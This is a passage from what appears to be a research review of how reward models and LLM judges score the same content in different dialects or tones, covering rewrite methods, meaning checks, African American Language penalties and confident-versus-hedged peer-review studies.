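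Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reward model really scores mainstream English 0.2 higher than equivalent AAL. If tidying adds 0.3 to the mainstream versions and clumsiness takes 0.2 from the AAL versions, RATE will report a gap of 0.7. The error has the same size and sign whichever dialect the original was in, so a larger or more balanced sample would not remove it. The planted-typo test could not have revealed this error either, because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions.

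The second assumption is also doubtful. A typo might lower the reward more in an AAL text than in a mainstream one if the reward model has learned to treat typos and AAL as signs of careless writing. RATE would then measure the dialect penalty for tidy texts, but not the extra penalty for texts as people actually type them.

A third kind of failure matters most for separating wording from content. RATE cancels changes that persist through both rewrites, but not changes that reverse along with the attribute. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o had to make a positive answer negative, and it turned a list of what a criminal justice degree is "able to" provide into a list of what it is "unable to" provide. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the original claim. RATE counts the whole change in reward as an effect of sentiment, although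 the answer's factual claims changed too.

The same could happen with the grammar of AAL. A rewriter might turn "He be funny", which means he is usually funny, into "He is funny", and then back into "He be funny". The final sentence matches the original, but the mainstream version in between has lost the meaning "usually".

*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining the scores of several LLM judges, splits the score difference between a text and its rewrite into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to what the judge should assess, other unwanted changes, and noise in the judge's scores. Averaging over many texts reduces the noise, and rewriting twice can remove many of the other unwanted changes, but accidental changes to content need a separate check.

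### Crossing positions with wordings

RATE measures the effect of one attribute. Testing whether a preference model favours a position for its content or its dialect also requires varying the position. A crossed design does this with four texts, in which each of two positions appears in the wording typical of each side.

Suppose position A is that rent control shrinks the supply of housing, and its supporters tend to write like policy analysts. Position B is that rent control protects tenants, and its supporters tend to write like activists. All four texts answer the question "What does rent control do?", and the scores are invented.

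| | In A's wording | In B's wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Position A** | "Rent control constrains housing supply by reducing returns on rental investment." **2.0** | "Rent control means fewer homes for our people, because nobody can make enough from renting them out." **1.1** |
| **Position B** | "Rent control reduces displacement among incumbent tenants by constraining annual rent increases." **1.8** | "Rent control keeps our people housed, because it stops landlords hiking the rent every year." **1.0** |

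Someone who collected texts as people normally write them would see only the top left and bottom right cells. In those cells, A beats B by 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, so the model appears to favour A's position.

The other two cells let us divide that gap between wording and content. Moving from B's wording to A's raises position A's score by 0.9 (2.0 − 1.1) and position B's by 0.8 (1.8 − 1.0), an average of 0.85. Moving from position B to position A raises the score by 0.2 in A's wording (2.0 − 1.8) and by 0.1 in B's wording (1.1 − 1.0), an average of 0.15. So wording accounts for 0.85 of the gap and content for 0.15. The two averages add up to the observed gap whatever the four scores are.

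Under the Bradley–Terry rule, A would win 73% of comparisons when each side uses its own wording, but only 55% when both use A's wording and 52% when both use B's.

It is best to report all four scores, because the averages can hide an effect of wording. Suppose the model gave each position 2.0 in its own side's wording and 1.0 in the other side's. The average effects of wording and content would both be zero, even though the model penalised people for not sounding like their own side. In the main example, the two wording effects are 0.9 and 0.8, so the average describes both fairly well.

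If people wrote the texts in the top left and bottom right cells and a language model wrote the other two, the comparison has the same flaw as a single rewrite. RATE's remedy also works here. The model can translate each original into the other side's wording and back, so that all four texts are written by the model.

A text's score can depend on which model reworded it, as *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) found. Two language models each rewrote consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, which varied the writer's apparent age, education, social status and type of area. An AI system then estimated how likely each version was to deserve a payment. Among versions of the same complaint, 47% of the variation in these estimates came from which model had written the rewrite, and only 1.6% from effects of the writer's apparent identity that held across both rewriters.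 A further 39% came from quirks of individual rewrites, possibly mixed with identity effects that appeared with only one rewriter. A study of wording should therefore compare texts from the same rewriter, then repeat the comparison with another.

### Rules, people or language models

Researchers have three main ways to produce the second version of a text. **Rule-based rewriting** applies grammatical changes that linguists have documented for a dialect. The changes are repeatable and open to inspection, but the researcher has to decide how often to apply each rule, and real speakers vary. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, applied its rules at the highest density on record for each dialect, as a deliberate worst case. Rules also leave out much of what people do when they write in a dialect, such as choosing different words or phrasing. *Evaluating Large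 Language Models on conversational African American English* reports that adding AAL features by rule to reasoning problems lowers language models' performance much less than having people rewrite the problems in AAL. A rule-based test could therefore exaggerate how often certain features occur and still underestimate the effect of the whole dialect.

Rule-based rewrites can also look more authentic than they are if they are checked for the same features the rules insert, because the check then mostly shows that the rules were applied. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) trained language models on Korean sentences that rules had converted into regional dialects, then counted a set of dialect markers reserved for the test in the models' own writing. Models whose training rules had included those markers achieved 91.8% of the gain that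 came from training on real dialect, but models whose rules had left them out achieved only 8.1%. The second group did no worse on measures that did not use a list of markers.

**Human rewriting** should give the most natural text if the writers speak the dialect. It is slow and expensive, so the datasets are small. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) lists one with 346 texts and another with about 1,200. Writers may also make unwanted changes, such as improving an argument while rewording it, or using a stronger dialect than they normally would because the task calls for it.

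Language models can produce thousands of fluent rewrites in a day and can handle registers that nobody has written rules for, but their mistakes are less predictable than those of written rules. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o often answered questions it was supposed to rewrite. When told to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". They recommend reading samples and revising the instructions until the rewrites look right, so the researcher still has to judge when they are good enough.

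One compromise is to start with dialect that people wrote. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* took 17,479 tweets in AAL and had a language model translate each into mainstream English and back. The model had to write AAL, the harder task, only when translating back. Tools that translate mainstream English into AAL have to produce the dialect without a human-written original.

### Checking that the meaning survived

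The most direct check is to ask native speakers of the dialect, who are the most likely to notice a missing "usually". For that tweet dataset, three native speakers of AAL read 2,000 of the examples. They agreed unanimously in 91% of cases on whether the meaning had stayed the same, and in 80% on whether the back-translated AAL sounded natural, compared with 87% for the original tweets. These figures measure how often the speakers agreed with each other, not how often they approved of a translation. Three people from two parts of the United States cannot represent every variety of AAL, and they did not read the other 15,000 or so examples.

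The questions checkers answer also matter. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), a study of LLM judges that score research ideas, had two people compare 320 ideas with their rewrites and assess whether the substance was the same, whether the apparent quality was the same, and whether the differences were mainly stylistic. The question about quality is risky because a checker swayed by wording may report a change in quality where there was none. Dropping those pairs would remove the most persuasive rewrites from the test.

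Automatic checks can cover every text, and the most common is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, where 1 means they point the same way. But a small edit can reverse a text's meaning while leaving most of its words in place. The table shows some scores from three studies, including *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) and *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026). The studies used different embedding models, so only scores from the same study are comparable.

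| Study | Change | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Frias | "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug" | 0.96 |
| *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* | "May be available" became "may very well be available" | 0.96 |
| *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* | One of those two sentences was negated | 0.98 |
| *Style over Substance* (peer review) | Hedges rose from 1.5 to 13.6 per 1,000 words | 0.998 |

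The hedged papers scored so highly partly because 72% of their sentences were unchanged. A score for a whole document can stay high even when a few claims have been altered.

Frias tested embedding models with a crossed design, in which pairs of instructions had either the same or opposite meanings and shared either many or few words. Models were measured on how often they scored a pair with the same meaning higher than a pair with opposite meanings, so guessing would get 50%. When the opposite pairs shared many words and the matching pairs few, as tends to happen in ordinary writing, most of the models got every comparison wrong. When shared words were balanced, they scored between 44% and 82%. Frias also examined a working system meant to catch rewrites that changed an instruction, and it caught none of 56. Changes from "must" to "should" were among those it handled worst. The test sets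 had only ten pairs of each type, but the result is a concern for studies of confidence and hedging, which make this sort of change.

Similarity scores can also err in the opposite direction, by being too low when a dialect rewrite preserves the meaning. In *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023) tested automatic measures of whether two texts match. They compared dialect edits that kept the meaning, such as changing "as recently as April" to the Indian English "recently only in April", with edits that changed the facts, such as replacing April with May. Several leading measures often gave the factual change the higher score. A researcher who used such a measure to filter rewrites might discard accurate AAL rewrites and keep mainstream English ones that changed the meaning.

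Factual-consistency scores are meant to measure whether each text supports the claims in the other. They are more sensitive to hedging, as the peer-review rewrites showed, but you can't tell from a lower score whether the rewrite changed a claim or only its tone. A related tool is a model trained to detect whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. It did well on Frias's first set of instructions but scored 53%, close to guessing, on a set written separately.

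A general-purpose LLM can check the rewrites instead. Priest had two LLMs list every factual difference between a complaint and its rewrite. Both detected at least 98% of deliberate changes to the facts. On the style rewrites, one reported an important change in 3.3% and the other in 11.7%. They agreed on which ones only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so an LLM that catches obvious errors may still be unreliable on subtle ones. Removing the rewrites that either LLM flagged made little difference to how often a complaint's outcome depended on its style, which suggests that factual slips were not the main cause.

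LLM checkers may also share the bias being tested. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse answer had the more appealing style. An LLM then judged each new pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where it agreed with the original human choice. Between 291 and 397 of 500 pairs passed for each type of rewrite or identity label. Some of the discarded pairs had probably changed in quality, but in others the style may have fooled the checker. Pairs that fooled the checker are the most likely to fool other judges, so discarding them could make every judge look more robust than it is.

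No check can prove that two texts mean exactly the same thing. Sun and colleagues note that some linguists doubt whether sentences in different dialects ever do, except where only pronunciation differs, so they use an obvious change of meaning as a benchmark. The same method works for preference models. Priest changed the facts of some complaints, for example by adding a documented bank error, and found that the three systems tested responded between 49 and 387 times more strongly to the facts than to the largest difference between styles. A preference model that reacted more to a change of dialect than to a false date would be giving wording too much weight, even if the two dialect versions were not perfectly equivalent.

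## Reward model scores for the same text in two dialects

Whether reward models appear to penalise African American Language (AAL) depends heavily on whether people or translation rules produced the text. In *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), all 17 reward models preferred mainstream American English to AAL produced by translation rules, but 11 of them leaned towards AAL when people had written it. A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), changed only the dialect of the question and found mostly small preferences in both directions. Reward models may well penalise AAL, but the penalty is probably smaller and less uniform than the results on translated text suggest.

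### A benchmark translated by rules

Mire and colleagues started from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer that the model should prefer, and a worse, rejected answer. People had picked the better answer for some items. For others, the benchmark's creators assumed that a strong AI model's answer was better than a weak one's. Mire and colleagues removed items containing computer code, since translation could break it, and kept 1,843 of the 2,985 items.

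They translated every prompt and answer into AAL in two steps. VALUE, a set of ten rules that Ziems and colleagues published in 2022, changes the grammar, such as by dropping "is" or replacing "is not" with "ain't". PhonATe, which Deas and colleagues published in 2024, respells words to reflect pronunciation, as in "wiff" for "with". In earlier checks, three AAL speakers reviewed more than 2,500 sentence pairs and found each VALUE rule accurate at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated PhonATe's versions of social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

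These ratings are less reassuring for a long answer than for a sentence. If a rule is right 91.4% of the time and an answer needs ten such changes, the chance that all ten are right is 0.914^10, or about 41%, assuming that mistakes are independent. Some of the translations that Mire and colleagues print contain obvious errors:

| Original | Translation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5." | "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." | The answer runs into the sum |
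| "I cannot fulfill that request." | "I cannot fulfill no request." | A refusal of one request became a refusal of all |
| "ways to manage any negative feelings" | "wase to manned any negative feelings" | "Manage" became a different word |
| "other types of financial crimes" | "other tops of financial crimes" | "Types" became a different word |

A reward model that scores these translations lower may be reacting to mistakes rather than to AAL.

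### Picking the better answer

Mire and colleagues measured how often each model gave the chosen answer a higher score than the rejected one. All 17 models did worse on the translated items, by 1 to 7 percentage points and 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them, after a correction for testing many models at once. The most accurate model, InternLM2-20B, fell from 89% to 85%.

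In one example, someone asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One model preferred a refusal when the exchange was in mainstream English, but preferred the answer "1234" when the same exchange was in AAL. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models may be less useful and less safe for people who write in AAL.

Part of the accuracy loss may come from a penalty on the translated text rather than a failure to interpret it, which would be less worrying. The rules left the PIN "1234" unchanged but made seven changes to the refusal. If a model scored the original refusal 1.0 and the PIN 0.6, and deducted 0.1 for each nonstandard form, the refusal would drop to 0.3 and lose even though the model had interpreted both answers correctly. In four of the eight failures that the paper prints, the rejected answer is a bare number or a one-line refusal, which gave the rules little to change. Eight hand-picked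 examples can't show how common this is.

The size of the loss is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *reWordBench* (2025) altered RewardBench items in various other ways, including paraphrasing, and found that reward models often lost substantial accuracy. Mire and colleagues did not test a version with a similar number of respellings unrelated to any dialect, so some of the 4-point loss may reflect a general weakness with unfamiliar text. AAL speakers would get worse service either way, but the remedy might be different.

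### The same text scored in each dialect

The accuracy test measures whether a model can rank two answers in the same dialect. To test whether models prefer one dialect, Mire and colleagues compared the score of each mainstream text with the score of its AAL version. They report the gaps as Cohen's d, which divides the average gap by a measure of spread so that models with different scoring scales can be compared. Positive values here mean a preference for mainstream English. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

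This comparison used the translated benchmark and 2,365 human-written pairs. Of those pairs, 2,019 were tweets in AAL with mainstream versions written by paid online workers. The rest came from online sources and transcribed speech.

| | Translated benchmark | Human-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect of the original | Mainstream | AAL |
| Source of the other version | Rules | People |
| Prompt | A question or request | None (an empty string) |
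| Range of effects (d) | 0.44 to 1.03 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Average effect | 0.68 | −0.07 |
| Models that preferred mainstream English | 17 of 17 | 6 of 17 |

Eleven models leaned towards AAL on the human-written pairs, but the effect was statistically insignificant in two of them and larger than 0.2 in only four. Still, the uniform and often large preference for mainstream English had disappeared.

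One explanation is that the translation rules created most of the effect on the benchmark. A check that Mire and colleagues ran for another purpose supports this. They used a classifier, trained on tweets from neighbourhoods with different racial make-ups, to estimate how much each text resembled AAL. Translation raised the average for the chosen answers only from 0.06 to 0.10. Among the human-written pairs, the mainstream versions averaged 0.19 and the AAL versions 0.39. So the texts that differed less in dialect, according to the classifier, produced by far the larger gaps in score. (The classifier probably also picks up topics and the general style of Twitter, so the comparison between the two sets is rough.)

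The direction of the rewriting matters too. Every model preferred the original to the rewrite on the benchmark, and most did on the human-written pairs, even though the originals were in different dialects. A general preference for unaltered text would produce this pattern. Let δ be the true preference for mainstream English, a the harm that the rules do to a text's score, and b the harm that human rewriting does. Using the average effects,

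δ + a = 0.68 and δ − b = −0.07.

If human rewriting does no harm, δ is −0.07, and the rules account for the whole effect on the benchmark. δ rises to about 0.3, a small to medium preference for mainstream English, if human rewriting does as much harm as the rules. The human rewriters probably did less harm than that, and may even have improved some tweets by correcting typos. But this calculation assumes the true preference is the same for both kinds of text, which there is good reason to doubt.

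The human-written texts had no prompts, so Mire and colleagues gave the models an empty prompt and presented each tweet as the answer. They acknowledge that the effect on the scores is unknown. A model that penalises AAL in an answer to a medical question might not do so in a tweet with no prompt, because it has learned little about what makes such texts good. The null result on average is therefore weak evidence that reward models are fair to AAL in ordinary use.

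The type of model also seems to matter. Five of the 17 were trained with direct preference optimization and so have only an implicit reward. The three largest effects in favor of human-written AAL (−0.65, −0.49 and −0.44) all came from this group. The 12 conventional reward models averaged about 0.02, with effects from −0.26 to 0.33. An implicit reward may be especially unreliable on a tweet without a prompt, so those three results should not be taken as evidence that the models favor AAL.

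Mire and colleagues also correlated each score with the classifier's estimate of how much the text resembled AAL. On the human-written set, higher estimates went with lower scores for 9 of the 17 models and higher scores for the other 8. They see this as partly reconciling the two sets of results. The correlation is weaker evidence than the paired comparison, because the tweets that most resemble AAL may also be shorter or ruder.

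On balance, the translation errors explain the large effects on the benchmark better than the empty prompt explains their absence on the tweets. The errors are visible, and they push every model's scores in the direction that Mire and colleagues observed. Because of the empty prompt, the tweet results can't rule out a moderate penalty on AAL, but it gives no particular reason to expect one.

### Answering in the user's dialect

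Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models still prefer answers in mainstream English when the user writes in AAL. They kept the question fixed and changed only the dialect of the answer. All 17 models preferred the mainstream answer whichever dialect the question was in. The average effect was 0.62 for questions in mainstream English and 0.57 for questions in AAL. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to reply to AAL in mainstream English, which Mire and colleagues describe as steering the conversation.

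But the AAL answers are the same rule-based translations as before, errors included, so this result is not independent evidence of a penalty. It is more informative about the effect of the question's dialect. Asking in AAL reduced the models' preference for a mainstream reply by only about 0.05. Either the models place little value on matching the user's dialect, or the errors in the AAL answers hid that preference.

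It isn't clear that models should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used mainstream English. Poor imitation may not be the whole reason. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans generally rated AAL written by three language models at least as highly as human AAL for coherence, for having features of the dialect, and for sounding like something a Black American might say. Some users may not want a machine to talk like them. If so, mainstream English is a reasonable default when the user has not asked for AAL.

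### Changing only the question

Yang avoided the problem of badly translated answers by not translating them. The study used ReDial, a set of 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and algorithms that AAL speakers had rewritten in their own dialect. Ten reward models scored the correct answer twice, once after the mainstream question and once after the AAL question. The wording of the answer stayed identical. If x is the question and y the answer, the gap is

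Δr = r(x_mainstream, y) − r(x_AAL, y).

The average gap differed significantly from zero for eight of the ten models. Five of the eight gave higher scores after mainstream questions and three after AAL questions. Because the models use different scales, the table also gives an effect size for each model, calculated from Yang's test statistics.

| Reward model | Average gap | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
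| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.48 | +0.42 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from the base model | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| QRM Llama 8B | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| Ai2 Llama 70B | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B (not significant) | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Skywork Llama 3B (not significant) | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| QRM Gemma 27B | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B, from the instruction-tuned model | −0.19 | −0.31 |

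The average effect is only 0.07, but the effect varies between models. If the score gaps follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.42 means that about 66% of the problems scored higher in mainstream English. Ai2's two 8-billion-parameter models score opposite dialects higher, although they differ mainly in whether the developers started from a base model or an instruction-tuned one.

The direction of the gap also varied by task. Across all ten models, the average gap was +0.43 for algorithms, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning. All but the mathematics result were statistically significant, and the largest effect size was 0.25. Yang concludes that every model changes its preference with the topic. The task averages are evidence against a uniform penalty on AAL, but they can't show that each model's preference changes.

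However, a gap of this kind may have no effect on training, because Bradley–Terry training allows a model's scores to include a different constant for each question. Yang's gaps include any difference between the constants for the mainstream question and its AAL version. Even a model that judges answers to both versions equally well can therefore be expected to produce some inconsistent gaps.

Mire and colleagues' test of answers in two dialects doesn't have this problem because the question stays the same. An assistant can learn to avoid AAL if AAL answers score lower, but it can't raise its score by changing the user's dialect. Yang's gaps would matter more if a developer kept only conversations above a fixed score as training data, because the developer might then drop conversations that began in AAL more or less often than others for no good reason.

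A more revealing test would give each model the same right and wrong answers to both versions of the question, and check whether the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks when the question is in AAL. Yang scored only the right answers. Mire and colleagues scored both, but translated them along with the question.

Yang also tested whether reward models give lower scores to dialect words in isolation. Using Christian and colleagues' method, the study presented single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Some, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in the dialect texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in the mainstream ones. Dialect items scored higher on average, with an effect of 0.24 for AAL, 0.39 for Chicano English, 0.40 for Singaporean English, 0.13 for Appalachian English and 0.03 for Indian English.

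This rules out a simple blacklist of AAL words as the cause of any penalty. It is not evidence that the models favour AAL, because the comparison uses average scores for unpaired texts, and the two lists differ in much more than dialect. For example, "calculate" is a strange answer to the question in any variety of English, and a casual word may suit a casual question.

### LLM judges and other languages

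LLM judges have shown a clearer preference for mainstream English when rating tweets rather than grading answers. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that make up most of Mire and colleagues' human-written set. Adapting Hofmann and colleagues' method for studying covert prejudice in language models, they had three models rate the content of each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they gave the mainstream versions better ratings on nearly every trait. The effects were small for many traits but reached 0.59 to 0.69 for being articulate.

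The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions side by side. The average effect increased by about 52% for DeepSeek-V3, though some versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase. Druckman found the reverse for framing effects in people, which shrank when participants saw both frames. One possible reason for the growth is that when two tweets mean the same thing, a judge has little besides dialect to tell them apart. Since many LLM judges compare two answers at once, tests that show them one text at a time may understate the gaps.

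These results weaken the objection that the human-written pairs are too similar to produce a penalty, since language models evidently react to the differences between the tweets when asked about certain traits. But a model that calls a tweet less articulate would not necessarily rate an answer as worse. Similarly, King and colleagues' listeners thought the AAL speaker less educated but did not find him measurably less credible. The mainstream versions may also be tidier and more formal, so some of the apparent reaction to AAL could be a reaction to informality. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two LLM graders penalised informal language more than any other style the paper tested, even when instructed not to.

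The AAL results tend to conflate how well a judge understands a language with whether it prefers that language, and studies of other languages help to separate the two. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) had four LLM judges compare 419 pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 78.8% in English to 72.8% in Chinese. But when the judges compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they called it a tie between 82% and 98% of the time, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. So a drop in accuracy like the one on the translated RewardBench does not by itself imply a preference against the less familiar variety.

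Other judges do favour English when the answers differ in content. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions, one in English and the other in one of 14 languages. A judge favours English if it is right more often when the correct answer is the English one. Most judges favoured English when the question was also in English. When the question was in the other language, some almost always favoured English and some almost always favoured the other language. The language of the answer generally mattered more than that of the question, which fits the small effect of the prompt's dialect in Mire and colleagues' steering test.

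Together, the two studies suggest that language may influence a judge's choice when it is unsure which answer is right. Familiarity explains only part of this effect. In the study of 14 languages, judges tended to prefer the answer they found more predictable, but the correlation was moderate, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and a preference for English remained when the two answers were equally predictable.

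There is much less evidence about how preference models score other dialects. Yang's results for Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English concern isolated words, not whole answers. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) counted American and British variants of the same words in public datasets for preference training, reward modelling and safety. About 81% were American, but the study did not score any text with a reward model. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compares varieties of Egyptian Arabic by the probability a language model assigns to them, which need not match how a reward model would score them.

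### What holds across the designs

Dialect affects reward model scores. On human-written AAL, 15 of Mire and colleagues' 17 models had a statistically significant preference one way or the other, and so did eight of Yang's ten when only the question changed. With this many texts, though, even effects of 0.05 and 0.06 were significant, and few users would notice a difference that small.

The claim that reward models consistently prefer mainstream English has much less support. It holds for all 17 models on text translated by rules, but for only six of them on text that people wrote. LLM judges also favor mainstream English when they rate a writer's apparent traits. So some penalty on AAL answers is plausible, particularly where a judge compares two texts directly, but nobody has measured it well.

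The research lacks a set of ordinary questions with answers written by AAL speakers. Researchers could translate each answer into mainstream English and back, then have AAL speakers check that the result keeps its meaning and sounds natural. Each reward model would score the AAL and mainstream versions after the same question, along with a third version that has about as many unusual spellings as the AAL version but no AAL features. If the AAL version still scored lowest, the gap would be hard to attribute to translation errors, an empty prompt or unfamiliar spelling.

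## Rewriting the same text to sound more expert or more certain

Language models often make errors when they rewrite text in AAL, which complicates the dialect tests. They write academic English well, so using them to make a text sound more expert or more certain carries less risk of such errors. Most preference models score hedged text lower, and some do so even when the hedged answer is wrong. The effect of technical or polished wording varies more with the task and the model.

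### Confident and cautious versions of the same papers

The largest experiment is Vasu, Joshi and colleagues' study of AI peer review, *Style over Substance*. It used 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. The confident version had fewer hedges ("may", "suggests") and more boosters ("clearly", "demonstrates"), and the cautious version had the reverse. The native-like version used a wider academic vocabulary and more varied sentences than the non-native-like version, though both were grammatical. Six LLMs then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

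The table shows how often each reviewer rated one version higher than the other. Each ratio is the number of wins for the first version divided by the number for the second.

| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Confident to cautious ratio | Native-like to non-native-like ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
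| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 1.1 |

All six preferences for confidence were statistically significant, and none of the differences in proficiency were.

The ratios leave out ties, so they can make a small effect look large. GPT-5.5 gave the confident and cautious versions the same rating 72% of the time, and its average ratings for the two differed by only about 0.1. The gap was about 0.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8 for GLM 4.7.

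A gap of 0.4 can still change whether a paper is accepted. With the acceptance threshold at 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21.0% of papers, and did the opposite for 2.8%. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since it also reached different decisions on 16% of the native-like and non-native-like pairs, but those decisions favored each version about equally often. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL hardly ever reversed a decision, because their average ratings were far above the threshold.

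Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest ratio in the table, yet its ratings of the original papers agreed with human reviewers' ratings more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other (0.882 against 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who checked only for agreement with people would have found nothing wrong.

Vasu and colleagues also combined the two changes in 126 of the papers. All six reviewers favoured confident but non-native-like papers over cautious but native-like ones, and the preference was significant for four of the reviewers.

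### Could the test have detected a proficiency effect?

The reviewers might have ignored proficiency only because the rewrites were too subtle to detect. To test this, Vasu and colleagues instructed them to give substantial weight to linguistic style, without mentioning native or non-native English, and repeated the comparison on 126 papers. The ratio in favour of native-like writing rose from 1.2 to 6.8 for GPT-5.5, from 0.8 to 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 1.1 to 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 1.6 to 2.9 for Gemma 3. These four models could evidently distinguish the versions but mostly disregarded the difference without that instruction.

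The planted bias had no significant effect on Qwen3 VL or GLM 4.7. But under the ordinary instructions, both gave native-like versions better marks for clarity, so they must have detected a difference too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same. Their marks for soundness, significance and evidence barely changed, which is how a good reviewer should treat slightly less polished prose. Confident wording, however, raised all six reviewers' marks on those three criteria.

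The null result does not rule out a modest effect. GPT-5.5 rated the two versions differently on only about 156 papers, so its true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.7. The result also applies only to fluent, grammatical English, because the non-native-like versions had none of the mistakes that many people make when writing in a second language.

### A penalty for hedges more than a reward for boosters

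The confident and cautious versions differed in both hedges and boosters, so Vasu and colleagues edited each separately with word lists and rules, and had three of the reviewers rate the results. Raising hedges in the confident versions from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words lowered all three reviewers' ratings. Removing the extra boosters significantly changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings. Adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered all three reviewers' ratings, perhaps because using "clearly" alongside "may" reads oddly.

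Comparisons with the original papers support the same conclusion. All six reviewers rated the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions above them. This is partly because the cautious rewrites changed the hedging more. The originals had few hedges, and the confident versions had about half as many, while the cautious versions had about nine times as many as the originals. Deleting hedges would therefore do little to raise an ordinary paper's rating, but adding many might lower it a lot.

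Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the originals an average of 5.29, the confident versions 4.74 and the cautious versions 4.52. Rewriting in either tone lowered scores by more than the gap between the two tones, possibly because the instructions required removing all references to appendices, which may have made the papers seem less thorough. Comparing two rewrites with each other, as RATE does, avoids this problem.

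### Did the claims stay the same?

Vasu and colleagues conclude that LLM reviewers reward confident rhetoric "independent of scientific content". This conclusion is too strong, because the cautious versions probably make weaker claims. The cautious versions had the lowest factual-consistency score of the four rewrites, even after hedges and boosters were removed.

The paper's sample rewrites, which use passages from the paper itself, show how this can happen. In the original, the researchers "evaluate" two properties of the rewrites. In the cautious version, they "attempt to assess" them, which leaves open whether they succeeded. The confident version also changes the content, turning the requirement that a rewrite "should preserve" the scientific content into a finding that it "preserves" the content. A reviewer who believed both versions would have a reason to rate the confident one higher.

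Other hedges in the samples are unwarranted. The cautious version says that the largest effect "appears to occur" for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the results table shows this directly. A careful human reviewer might also mark a paper down for such a hedge.

So the penalty could be a reaction to weaker claims, misplaced doubt, harder-to-read prose, or cautious language itself. Editing the hedges separately doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a new hedge can introduce all four at once.

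Comparing accepted and rejected papers gives a rough test of the more charitable explanations. If reviewers were matching tone to evidence, they should penalize caution less in weak papers than in strong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits this slightly, since it preferred the confident version of 44% of accepted papers and 37% of rejected ones. But the other reviewers showed no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5 preferred the confident version of 20% of both. This suggests that the reviewers penalize hedging in general, though a conference's decision is a noisy measure of the strength of a paper's evidence.

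### Hedged answers to questions with known answers

Factual questions make a better test, because the researcher knows whether the doubt is justified. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model that can do the task should rank four answers. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and +U the addition of "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Then

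r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

Expressing doubt should lower a correct answer's score slightly, if at all, and raise a wrong answer's score. A hedged correct answer should still score higher than any wrong answer.

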